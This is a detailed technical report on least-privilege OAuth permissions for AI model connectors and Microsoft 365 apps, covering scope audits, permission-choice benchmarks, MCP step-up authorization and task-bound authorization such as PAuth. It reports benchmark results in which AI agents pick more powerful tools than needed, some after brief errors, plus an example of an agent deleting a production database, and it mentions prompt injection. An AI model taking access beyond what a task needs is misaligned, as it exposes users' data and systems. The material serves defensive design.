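### The audit of ChatGPT and Claude

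Zhu and colleagues ran this calculation on the nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors whose totals appeared earlier. These six had an excess ratio above 1:

| Connector | Methods requested | Methods needed | Avoidable | Excess ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2.40 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 | 1.76 |
| Claude, "Google Storage" | 45 | 27 | 18 | 1.67 |
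| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 | 1.56 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 | 1.10 |

Whether a connector requests too much depends on how many of the requested methods its tools need, not on the length of the request. In the researchers' data, Claude's and ChatGPT's Notion connectors both requested all 32 Notion methods. Claude's tools needed nearly all of them, while ChatGPT's needed fewer than half. Claude's Calendar connector requested 15 methods and ChatGPT's requested 12, but Claude's tools needed all 15.

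The "Google Storage" row in Zhu and colleagues' table of connectors most likely describes Google Drive, the service that people connect to these assistants. Their text attributes Claude's excess to its Google Drive integration, although their data list Google Drive and Google Storage as separate applications, with 58 and 81 methods. Zhu and colleagues also describe the scope behind the excess as optional. If users could decline it, some of them granted only the 27 methods that the tools needed.

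The number of avoidable methods doesn't measure how much harm a connector could do. ChatGPT's Dropbox and Gmail connectors had almost the same number, 19 and 18. For Dropbox, Zhu and colleagues single out access to information about sharing and collaborators, which is a privacy risk. Gmail's avoidable methods included ones that change and delete mail.

Separately counting the methods that change data would help, although it doesn't settle every comparison. Xu found that one grant can allow fewer methods than another but more methods that change data. A reviewer could also list the avoidable methods by name, since 18 or 19 lines are quick to read.

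The audit predates the write tools that both companies added in 2026. For example, tests for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) in late May and early June included asking ChatGPT to send an email. The connectors now need more methods, so a repeat of the audit might find lower ratios.

Adding tools to lower the ratio would not make the connectors safer. If a connector already has permission to delete mail and the developer adds a delete tool, the permission is no longer excess and the ratio falls, but the assistant can now delete mail by mistake. A company that has switched off the delete tool should therefore leave that tool out of the first step. The ratio then shows how much access the company is granting for tools it doesn't use.

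### Asking a language model to choose

An assistant could in principle do the fourth step itself. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the methods that a task would call and the scopes that each method accepts, then asked for the smallest set of scopes that would be sufficient. The tasks were synthetic and covered ten real applications. The three proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open-source models did so in 20% to 34%.

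When the proprietary models erred, they usually chose too much permission, and they rarely chose too little except with Outlook. The next table shows the average excess ratio of each model's choices, measured against MiniScope's answer.

| Model | One method, one application | Several methods, one application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
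| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |

The best models made frequent but mostly small errors. GPT-5 differed from MiniScope on about 40% of the Gmail tasks that needed only one method, and on 44% of the Drive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed on 65% and 67%. The proprietary models made few or no errors on single-method tasks for Dropbox, Outlook and Zoom.

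The difference comes from how the providers organise their scopes. In a flat catalogue such as Dropbox's, each method accepts one scope, so the model only has to look it up. In a nested catalogue such as Gmail's, a method may accept a narrow scope and several broader ones that contain it. The model then has to work out what else each scope allows, which may not be clear from the names. In Zhu and colleagues' data, at least one Outlook method accepts `Mail.Read` but not `Mail.ReadWrite`, even though the second name suggests that it includes everything the first allows. The researchers blame such names for the cases in which models requested too little access to Outlook.

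Some of the errors may have been sensible choices. MiniScope's answer is based on a count of API methods, so a model that chose `drive.file` over `drive.readonly` would probably be marked wrong, even though `drive.file` reaches fewer files.

Tasks that involved several applications were much harder. GPT-5 missed the smallest set of permissions for 34% of requests in one group of three applications and for 80% in another. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt, which had to describe all three catalogues.

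In Xu's more recent test, six frontier models did far better. Xu offered them sets of Microsoft permissions that were all sufficient, though some were larger than necessary, and asked for the one that granted least. The models avoided the unnecessarily large sets in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. These models were newer, but the task was also easier, because they chose from a short list instead of assembling a set themselves.

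Models can also choose a more powerful tool than they need while working on a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of 11 models picked the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

An auditor has little reason to rely on a model for this step. MiniScope's solver and checks ran on an ordinary computer and added 1% to 6% to the time a task took, while asking a model cost about $0.06 per request. A model may be more useful for the second step, which requires reading code or documentation to find out which methods a tool calls.

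### Comparing an app with its peers

A reviewer who has no list of tools can compare an app's permissions with those of similar apps. Longo and colleagues did this for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 apps in September 2025 but did not show their full permissions. The researchers therefore combined data from Microsoft's stores, automatic installations in a test organisation, and a list of apps in use at their university. Removing duplicates and unusable entries left the 1,069 apps mentioned earlier.

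The automatic installation produced permissions for only 432 apps. Others failed at the consent step, required registration with the vendor, or requested no permissions, so an app may be missing even if its vendor concealed nothing. Because the 432 apps are not a random sample, the proportions below may not hold for the whole marketplace.

The comparison had three stages:

1. A program sorted the apps by description into 24 groups, such as workspace booking and AI meeting assistants.
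2. Within each group, three anomaly-detection programs looked for apps with unusual sets of permissions.
3. The researchers kept only the apps that all three programs had flagged.

This left 139 apps, or 13%. Requiring the programs to agree was sensible, because each one alone raised many false alarms. When Longo and colleagues altered some apps' permissions as a test, the programs caught 61% to 91% of the altered apps but also flagged 31% to 39% of the others.

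To show which permissions made an app unusual, the researchers gave each one a "surprise score". If a share p of the N apps in a group request a permission, the score for an app that requests it is:

S = −log p ÷ log N

For an app that doesn't request the permission, 1 − p replaces p. A score of 1 means the app is the only one in its group to request the permission, or the only one not to.

Longo and colleagues then inspected eight of the flagged apps by hand. In four of them, they questioned permissions that could affect a whole organisation:

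| App | Purpose | Questionable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation Tracker | Managing time off | Change every user's calendar |
| Seismic for Outlook | Sharing sales material | Read the whole staff directory |
| monday.com | Managing projects | Read and change how all users prove their identity at login |
| Officely | Booking desks | Delete any chat message and change the members of any chat |

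The monday.com permission is the most alarming, because a thief who could change login methods might take over accounts. Longo and colleagues describe it in their text as allowing both reading and changing, but list only the read-only version in their table of examples. An administrator should check which version the app requests today.

A low score can be misleading. Vacation Tracker's calendar permission scored only 0.30, meaning that about three in ten apps in a group of 59 requested it. The permission was dangerous because Vacation Tracker held it as an application permission rather than a delegated one.

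The same distinction matters for Longo and colleagues' broader finding that many apps request organisation-wide access, because they treat the ending `.All` as a sign of it. One of their examples is Mindomo, a mind-mapping app with `Files.ReadWrite.All`. If that is a delegated permission, it covers only the files that the user can open. The Vacation Tracker and Seismic cases are clearer because the researchers identify those permissions as application permissions. They do not report how many of the 1,069 apps had organisation-wide access.

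They judge that six of the eight inspections support their method, but by their own descriptions, only the four apps in the table requested too much. Of the other four, TeamOrgChart requested too little for its stated purpose, and Podio's broad permissions suited its work. Brochesia and Vizerto requested only permissions limited to particular teams or chats. This is good practice, but the programs flagged them because so few apps do it.

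This method misses excess permissions that are common among similar apps, as it did with HubSpot and Applauz. Both apps' own descriptions present them as notification tools, but they request permission to read Teams conversations. The programs ranked them among the most ordinary apps in their group because many other notification apps request the same permission. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used as a second check, rated both apps' permissions as risky and inconsistent with their descriptions.

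Comparing apps with their peers is therefore most useful for deciding which to examine first. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested between 10 and 20. An administrator choosing between two such apps could ask the vendor of the one requesting more what the other permissions are for. Asking the same question about ChatGPT's Gmail connector in 2025 would have revealed that it requested more than it needed, since Claude's needed the same number of methods, 32, and requested no more.

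## Choosing when two sets of permissions would both do

A vendor who agrees to request less access has to choose which permissions to request. The choice was clear for the Gmail connector that searches and drafts, because `gmail.modify` allowed everything the narrower pair of scopes did and more. In other cases, either of two sets of permissions would be enough for the task, but each allows something the other doesn't.

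### When there is no smallest grant

Let N be the set of operations that a task needs, and S the set that a grant allows.

- A grant is sufficient if N ⊆ S.
- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of S.
- Two grants are unrankable if each allows at least one operation that the other doesn't.

Suppose a task only needs to read customer records. One scope allows reading and deleting those records, and another allows reading records, contacts and calendars. If the provider offers nothing narrower, both grants are minimal, and neither contains the other. The read-only scope allows three operations rather than two, but a reviewer who fears deletion would still choose it.

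Xu searched Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables for such cases. One is reading basic information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Another is managing app registrations, the records that identify programs to Microsoft 365. The table counts methods for Google and endpoints, the equivalent, for Microsoft.

| Task | Sufficient grant | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
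|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery project information | `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| BigQuery project information | `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |
| App registrations | `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 243 | 153 |
| App registrations | `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` | 297 | 20 |

The `bigquery` scope reaches about half as many methods as the alternative, but more than twice as many that change something. The Microsoft choice is less balanced, because the last grant reaches 22% more endpoints than the alternative but 87% fewer that change anything.

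Xu classified 61 methods in a scope named "read-only" as changing something. Some of them may only read data, because Xu classified methods mainly by the type of web request they use.

The BigQuery dilemma may also be avoidable. Google's reference page for one of the two project methods lists `bigquery.readonly` as another accepted scope, and Google Cloud's page for the other method appears to list it too. Judging by its name, this scope allows only part of what `bigquery` allows, so a reviewer should prefer it. Xu worked from Google's machine-readable tables, which may not match these pages. Checking the provider's current documentation may therefore show that a reviewer doesn't have to choose.

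### How often this happens

For each task, Xu looked up which scopes allow each operation, then listed the combinations of scopes that cover all the operations. A program discarded any combination that allowed everything another sufficient combination did, plus more. If several different grants remained, the task had no single smallest grant.

| Permissions | Tasks | Tasks with no single smallest grant |
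|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, delegated, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, delegated, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Xu generated these tasks from the tables. A Google task consists of all the methods for one type of object, and a Microsoft task groups endpoints with similar addresses. Xu did not observe the tasks in use, so the results don't mean that a third of real Microsoft requests involve such a choice. The Google figure may also be too high if the machine-readable tables omit other scopes like `bigquery.readonly`.

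However, the same choices recur. The 90 Google tasks without a single smallest grant involved only 24 distinct sets of competing grants, so a reviewer who settles one case may be able to reuse the decision for other tasks.

The competing grants can also differ greatly in how many operations they cover. In half of Google's 24 sets, the widest grant covered at least twice as many operations as the narrowest. For Microsoft's delegated permissions on work accounts, the median ratio of widest to narrowest was 3.6. One grant for editing a Teams channel message covered six operations and another covered 265.

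### Why a privilege level hides the choice

Microsoft gives almost every permission a `privilegeLevel` from 1 to 4. A reviewer could use it to choose between two options when their levels differ, but often they are the same. For example, a program that lists and creates OAuth permission grants across an organisation can use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11, and both are level 4.

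Xu found that both grants had the same level in 67.4% of unrankable pairs for delegated permissions on work accounts, and in 74.4% for application permissions. They also had the same level in 61% of the pairs in which one grant plainly contained the other, so part of the problem is that four levels are too few. Microsoft's separate marker for permissions that need an administrator's consent can help. The two grants differed on this marker in 148 of the delegated pairs, including 90 in which they had the same level.

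Google publishes no such level, but it advises developers that many scopes overlap and that it is best to use one that isn't "sensitive". Following this advice may spare developers a review, but it doesn't show them which of two grants could do less harm.

Anyone designing a more detailed scale would still have to decide which risks count for more. Xu compared grants by the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether they include administrative functions. In 28.7% of unrankable Google pairs, each grant scored higher than the other on at least one of these measures. The figure was 15.7% for Microsoft's application permissions and 23.4% for delegated permissions on work accounts.

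### Benchmarks with one right answer

Tests of whether AI agents take too much access usually avoid this difficulty by design. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built tools for email, online shopping and file management at five privilege levels, and arranged them so that each request had one lowest sufficient option. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPrivBench, the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and all six can do the job. Human reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

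Agents often took more privilege than they needed, even when a clear answer was available. The FORTIS test first asked ten models to choose a "skill", a set of written instructions for one kind of task. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill with too much privilege. They failed on 3.3% to 16.7% when the request almost stated the authority needed, and on 75.3% to 87.3% when its wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

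The models then had to choose tools for an assigned skill, and failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of requests. This result is harder to interpret because FORTIS counts any tool outside the reference answer as excess privilege, so a model that chose a different but equally narrow tool would fail.

In ToolPrivBench, the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An assistant may switch to a more powerful tool just because a service was briefly unavailable.

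Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool, for example "administer, cost 9/10", or told the model to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, or did both. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions increased most.

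| Added information | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The model tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then often used the powerful one. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the instruction and labels together.

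The labels didn't need to be exact. Two smaller models kept most of the benefit when 30% of the labels were replaced with random numbers. A rough label can therefore steer a model away from a tool with obviously excessive permissions, although it can't settle a choice between sets of permissions that can't be ranked.

AuthBench tests a harder task, in which a model must write the permissions itself. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* describes its 120 tasks, in which models set read, write and execute rights on individual files. The models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that it didn't. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of error more consistently. According to Xu, the AuthBench researchers recognise that a task may have several sufficient sets of permissions, but they still score against the smallest set.

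### What models choose among minimal grants

Xu also asked six frontier models to pick one grant from each set of minimal grants. When they saw only the permission names, the models chose the grant with the fewest operations in 54.6% of decisions and the one with the most in 20.6%. All six chose the same grant for only 39.8% of the sets.

Telling the models how many operations each grant allowed raised the rate at which they chose the narrowest grant to 79.9%. Three of the models then chose it almost every time, while the other three chose it in 53.1% to 76.5% of decisions.

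The test mentioned earlier added needlessly large grants to the options and told the models to grant as little as possible. The models nearly always chose a minimal grant, but they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. A benchmark that only checks whether a grant is minimal would give nearly all of these choices a perfect score.

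The same model may not make the same choice each time. When Xu repeated the choice five times with some randomness in the models' output, a model chose the same way every time in 73.7% of cases. A company that lets an assistant choose its own scopes could therefore approve different access for two identical tasks.

### Asking one step at a time

Step-up authorization could make the total grant larger than necessary, because the narrowest scope for each operation may not be part of the smallest grant that covers them all. Xu tested this on 23,448 invented workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google interface. Choosing the narrowest scope at every step produced a smallest possible grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Even choosing the widest minimal option at every step produced a larger grant than necessary in only 5.5% of cases.

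This works with Google's scopes because many of the broader ones include everything a narrower one allows. A Gmail connector that starts with `gmail.readonly` and later adds `gmail.modify` can do no more than one that requested `gmail.modify` at the start. Microsoft's file lacks the information needed to repeat the test, so the result may not hold for Microsoft 365 or for workflows that use several services.

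### A rule for reviewers and approvers

If one sufficient set of permissions includes everything in another and more, the reviewer should discard the larger set. If several sets remain, the company must decide whether reach or the power to change things matters more for this connector. Reach matters more where the worst outcome is a leak, as with the customer records stolen through Drift. The power to change things matters more for a production system, where a single call can do the damage, as at PocketOS.

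The decision is often easier than it sounds. The grant with less reach had more power to change things in only 12.7% of the unrankable Google pairs, and in about 5% to 6% of the Microsoft pairs in the two larger groups. In the other pairs, limiting reach doesn't conflict with limiting the power to change things, although the grants may still differ in which services they reach.

A connector that only needs to read a few selected files could use either `drive.file` or `drive.readonly`. To choose between them, the reviewer has to compare the files each one covers as well as the methods it allows.

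Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For app registrations, the approver would see both options from the table at the start of this section, with their operation counts, the services they reach and any administrative functions. If the organisation is mainly concerned about unwanted changes, `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` is the better choice. If it is more worried about exposing its directory, the approver should also compare what each option can read.

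A provider can remove the need to choose by adding a permission that covers only the operations the competing grants share. A new permission can also add a better option without removing the choice. AdminDroid, a Microsoft 365 software vendor, lists `AppRegistration.Create`, the last grant in that table, among three new permissions for narrower tasks. Because the available permissions can change, the approval record should include a date and the rejected alternatives. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) suggests looking for newer permissions in the GitHub source document for Microsoft's permissions reference, which usually changes before the online documentation does.

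## How to build a connector that asks for less

Even after working out the smallest set of scopes for a connector, a developer can still reduce what each user grants, because few people need every tool. The table lists designs from easiest to most ambitious.

| Design | What it limits | Who has to do extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write access | Actions | The connector's developer |
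| Limits on items | Files, sites or chats | The developer, and whoever chooses the items |
| Step-up authorization | How early the connector gets access | The developers of the connector and the assistant |
| Structured requests | Actions, objects and amounts | The provider and the developer |
| Authorization for one task | The details of each call | Every provider the task involves |

### Separating reading from writing

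The simplest design is two connections, one for reading and one for writing, each with its own token. Someone who only wants summaries never makes the write connection, and anyone who steals the read token can't use it to change anything. But the developer has to maintain two registrations and perhaps take both through the provider's review, and users who want both kinds of access must connect twice.

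Google's *How to handle granular permissions* instead recommends "incremental authorization", which adds each new scope to those the user granted earlier, so the app manages only one token. This saves work but undoes the separation, because the token used to search mail can then also be used to send it.

A developer can also keep one connection and make the write scopes optional. Google shows a checkbox for each permission when an app requests more than one scope for a user's data, so a connector that requests only `gmail.modify` gives the user nothing to untick. If it also requests `gmail.readonly`, which looks redundant, the user should be able to decline `gmail.modify` and still search mail. Grok users can probably untick the `drive` scope, which xAI marks as optional.

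Google exempts Workspace apps that an organisation has marked as trusted from the checkboxes, so employees using those apps may still have to accept or refuse the whole request. Google (2025) announced that it was extending the checkboxes to web apps and Workspace add-ons built with Apps Script, including when a grant expires and the user has to consent again.

Cloudflare now lets developers who build on its platform mark some scopes as optional, and users can deselect those on the consent screen. *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* (Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez) gives MCP servers as an example of apps that request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use them all. In the post's sample configuration, an app requests four scopes, and the user can refuse write access to a data store but not to the scripts in their Cloudflare account.

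Optional scopes make the connector harder to build, because it has to work with whatever combination the user grants. Two optional scopes allow four combinations, and five allow 32. Google tells developers to check which scopes each user granted, turn off features that need scopes the user didn't grant, and ask again only when the user clearly wants one of those features.

Making scopes optional may also change little if they start out selected, as they do at Cloudflare. Morrow (2026), who leads development of GitHub's MCP server, reports in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that about 17% of users used the server's read-only mode, and that most people kept the default settings even though changing them took only a small edit to a file. A developer who wants read-only access to be the norm should leave write scopes out of the first request and add a separate button for them, such as "Allow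 drafting".

### Limiting items as well as actions

A read-only connector can still copy a whole Drive. A connector that uses the `drive.file` scope with Google's file picker can reach only the files it created and those the user selects. Google tells developers not to request a broad Drive scope if their features only upload, download or delete specific files. The picker shows previews and can filter by file type. Google offers a version for desktop and mobile apps.

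In Microsoft 365, administrators or owners usually choose which items an app can reach. An app with the `Sites.Selected` permission can't open a SharePoint site until an administrator gives it a role, such as read or write, on that site. In Teams, "resource-specific consent" limits a permission to a single team or chat, so an app can read messages in the team that installed it but not in others. These limits suit a connector for one project better than a general assistant, because someone has to update the app's access whenever work moves to another site.

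Limits of this kind don't work when the connector has to search a whole account. A user who knows which contract they need can pick it, but people often ask an assistant because they don't know where something is. To find the contract, the connector must already have access to every file that might be the right one.

Google's own Drive connector still requests read access to the whole Drive, because it pairs `drive.file` with `drive.readonly`. *Configure the Drive MCP server* lists 15 tools, including ones that update files and move them to the trash. The pairing limits the damage from a mistaken edit or deletion, but a thief with the token could still read every file. Google recommends `drive.readonly` to outside developers only if their app needs to show users their files and a picker "justifiably does not fit".

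A developer could compromise by combining `drive.metadata.readonly` with `drive.file`. The assistant would search titles, dates and folders, then ask the user to open the right file through the picker. It would miss a contract whose title doesn't match the question, and it would still see every title. The metadata scope is also restricted, so the developer would have to go through Google's longer review.

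Google has scopes for add-ons that run inside Gmail. One of them, `gmail.addons.current.message.readonly`, lets the add-on view messages only while it is running. These scopes don't require an outside security assessment. They would suit a "summarise this email" button in Gmail, but not an assistant that searches the mailbox from its own website.

### Asking when a tool first needs access

Step-up authorization lets a connector start with read access and request more when the user first needs it. The current rules are in the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The next release is planned for 30 March 2027, and the draft changes so far are minor and don't affect step-up.

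Suppose an assistant has connected to a mail server with a scope called `mail:read`, and the user asks it to save a draft. The server refuses the call:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="mail:draft"
```

The full reply also says where to find the server's authorization details. Under Model Context Protocol's rules, the assistant's software should then do the following:

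1. It reads the missing scope from the reply.
2. It combines that scope with the ones it has requested before.
3. It sends the user to the authorization server to approve the combined set.
4. It retries the call with the new token. After a few failures it should give up.

The second step is a set union:

next request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes in the server's reply

Here the next request is for `mail:read` and `mail:draft`. WunderGraph's endless loop, described earlier, happened because the client replaced the old scope with the new one. Soormally traces this to a conflict between two standards. Under an earlier version of MCP, the server was supposed to repeat the scopes the client already had, so the client could treat the reply as a complete list. Under the older standard for bearer tokens, the reply should name the scopes needed for the requested resource. WunderGraph's server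 followed the bearer-token standard, but the client treated its reply as a complete list.

Soormally proposed making the client responsible for tracking its scopes, because a server that doesn't keep a record of each client can't easily track them. The July revision does this and also requires servers to recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one, so that a token with full mail access doesn't trigger a request for `mail:read`.

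Requesting the union of scopes can be a problem when the user has refused one. Under the July rules for step-up, the client combines the new scope with those it previously requested, though another passage in the same document refers to those previously granted. A client that follows the first wording could ask again for calendar access the user has declined, when the user only wants to save a draft. Google's rule against asking again until the user wants the feature that needs the access would prevent this.

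Developers also have to decide which tools to show before the user has granted every scope. If a tool is hidden, the model can't call it and trigger a step-up request for the missing scope. With a classic personal access token, GitHub can read the scopes at startup, so it hides the tools they don't allow. For OAuth connections to its hosted server, it instead requests missing scopes when a tool needs them.

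The user's software must support step-up too. Morrow describes working on it with VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. But a user of Cursor, another code editor, reports in the forum post *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to approve the missing scope without logging out. A developer can't assume that every assistant will show a consent screen when the server reports a missing scope.

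### Why grants grow, and how to shrink them

Step-up authorization only adds scopes, so a user who approves sending for one urgent email in March may still have a connector that can send in November. The client can request a narrower access token when it refreshes the old one, and the Model Context Protocol advises servers to accept such tokens. But under the OAuth standard the refresh token keeps its full scope, so a thief who can use it still gets everything the user ever approved. Removing the extra access requires a new, smaller grant after the old one has expired or been revoked.

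This also matters to a developer who wants to narrow an existing connector, because changing the code doesn't reduce the tokens that users have already issued. Google's procedure has four stages:

1. Test the narrower scopes in a separate project.
2. Add them to the live project and wait for approval. Using them earlier shows users a warning that Google hasn't verified the app.
3. Revoke the old tokens, preferably while people are using the app, and ask for consent again.
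4. Remove the broad scopes from the app's registration.

Revoking tokens while nobody is using the app makes background jobs fail until the user returns.

A grant also remains in effect when the user is no longer present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database three hours after the user approved a broad write scope. MCP has no standard way for a server to require a more recent login before such an action.

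WorkOS recommends pausing dangerous calls and sending the user to a web page to approve them, and it sells login software that can do this. Each approval should work only once, and only for the user and exact arguments it was given for. Otherwise an agent could get approval to delete a test file and then use it to delete something else. The server must also check who opens the page, because an attacker could start an operation and trick another user into approving it.

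Before actions such as sending email or trashing files, Google's Workspace servers send a confirmation form, which the assistant's software shows to the user. Google suggests setting the assistant's own prompts for these servers to "Always allow" so that the user isn't asked twice. Software that can't show the form can use a second address with fewer tools. The form lets the user catch a model's mistake, but a thief running their own software could presumably fill it in. A separate page that requires a fresh login is harder to get past.

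MCP's maintainers also plan work on agents that start other agents, which should get less authority than the agent that started them. For now, developers have to build that restriction themselves.

### Requests that name the object and the limit

A scope such as `mail:read` can't express "mail from one supplier since Monday". OAuth has an extension for this, called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). Instead of relying on scope names alone, the client sends a structured description of the access it wants. A mail provider could define a request like this:

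```json
[{
  "type": "mail_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "sender": "Northgate Supplies",
  "received_after": "2026-11-30"
}]
```

The standard defines the `type` and `actions` fields. The provider would have to define `mail_access`, `sender` and `received_after`, show them clearly on the consent screen, and check them on every call. A provider that doesn't recognise the type must refuse the request, so a developer can't add limits that the provider doesn't support.

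The main obstacle to using RFC 9396 is limited support. The Google, Microsoft, Slack and GitHub requests described earlier all use named scopes or permissions. MCP doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, and its step-up reply names only scopes. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reply for cases where a token lacks other details that a server requires, but that draft expired on 1 January 2026. A developer can check whether a provider's authorization server publishes a list called `authorization_details_types_supported`. A company that runs both the connector's server and its authorization server could adopt the extension itself.

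Sharma and colleagues object that each call would still need its own approval and that the user would have to know every value in advance. This objection is strong for payments, where each transfer has its own amount and recipient, but weaker for reading, since the request above would cover a search and every matching message the assistant then opened. For connectors that search mail or files, limiting access by sender, folder or date would remove much of the unneeded access without a prompt for each call.

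### Permission for a single task

PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues proposed in March 2026, uses the task itself as the permission. For example, a user might tell an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it with a list of the available tools.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. The model can't see web pages or other outside data, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it there.
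3. Ordinary software works out which calls the bank should expect. Chase should expect one transfer to the Citi account, for a quarter of the balance Citi reports, and only if that balance is over $1,000.
4. Citi gives the agent the balance, $1,200, with a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300. Chase checks the signature and the condition, calculates the amount itself, and allows the transfer.

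If a prompt injection makes the agent request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to proceed. The method also works when the user doesn't know a value. In another test, a user asks to refund $10 that a friend has just sent, and the bank takes the recipient from its own signed record of the payment.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. (Their benchmark is called AuthBench, like the unrelated test of file permissions mentioned earlier.)

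| Wording of the tasks | Tasks that ran without a prompt | Off-task calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include missing details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" means PAuth prompted the user, so a careless user could still approve an attack. The perfect score in the second row also depends on requests that few people would write on their own. One task was originally to update next month's rent payment, and the rewritten version added the payment's subject and the new amount, 1,200. The agent can rewrite the request, but the user must then check the new text before signing it.

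PAuth would probably be less convenient for a mail connector's everyday work. It can't predict text that a language model writes, so it treats that text as never matching and prompts the user. By that logic, "reply to this supplier and suggest a new date" would trigger a prompt unless the user had approved the exact reply in advance. PAuth suits payments and bookings better because their important details are short and checkable.

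It is also unclear how often the translation would be wrong on harder requests. GPT-4.1 translated all the tasks correctly, and three other models correctly translated the subsets they were given, but most of the tasks were clear and self-contained. A mistranslation would usually block a legitimate call, since PAuth refuses any call that doesn't match the program. But if the agent misinterpreted the task in the same way as the translation, PAuth could authorize the wrong action.

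Providers would have to make each server run a language model, keep a signing key, check other servers' signatures and inspect every call before its tool runs. The existing tools and the agent could stay as they are. In the tests, the model cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, with a separate charge for each server. Servers would also see the user's request. In the tested system, every connected server received the full text, so a chat service could learn about an unrelated bank transfer.

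A company that can't wait for providers could run a proxy that checks each call and then uses an ordinary OAuth token. The provider wouldn't have to change anything, but the proxy would hold a token with the usual broad scopes, so anyone who broke into it could do as much as a token thief can today.

PAuth checks a call but not everything the call may produce. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order and the payment are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials. This problem matters for connectors that can create accounts, tokens or servers. Zhu and Wang's system withholds anything an agent acquires until the system has checked what the new resource can do. In a test, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40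 unsafe ones, although the researchers wrote those sequences themselves.

### Do finer permissions mean more prompts and failed tasks?

The number of permission prompts depends on the connector's design. Suppose an assistant makes 300 calls in a month, 60 of which save drafts or send mail, and the connector has separate scopes for reading, drafting and sending. If users had to approve every write, they would see 60 prompts. Step-up authorization asks once for each new scope, so they would see at most three consent screens if the grant lasted all month.

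A developer can still divide scopes too finely. WunderGraph's server has one scope for connecting, another for listing tools and a third for calling them, besides the scopes for individual tools. A client that requested each scope only when it was needed could show three consent screens before it read any records. Nobody can use the connector without the first three scopes, so the initial request should include all three.

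Sharma and colleagues argue that PAuth's finer permissions mean fewer prompts. In their benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Without PAuth, a user who wanted the same protection would have to check every call, including intermediate figures they never asked to see. But most people don't check every call today, so PAuth's questions about the 29 vaguely worded tasks could be an extra burden for them.

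There is less evidence on failed tasks. WunderGraph's loop and the Cursor report show that step-up has failed in real software, but not how often. Morrow estimates that more than 95% of calls to GitHub's server succeed. Morrow says the failures include attempts to write to repositories without permission, but gives no separate figure for them. Cloudflare has counted more than a million authorizations of outside apps since June, but Vargas and colleagues don't report how many users deselected a scope or how many apps then stopped working.

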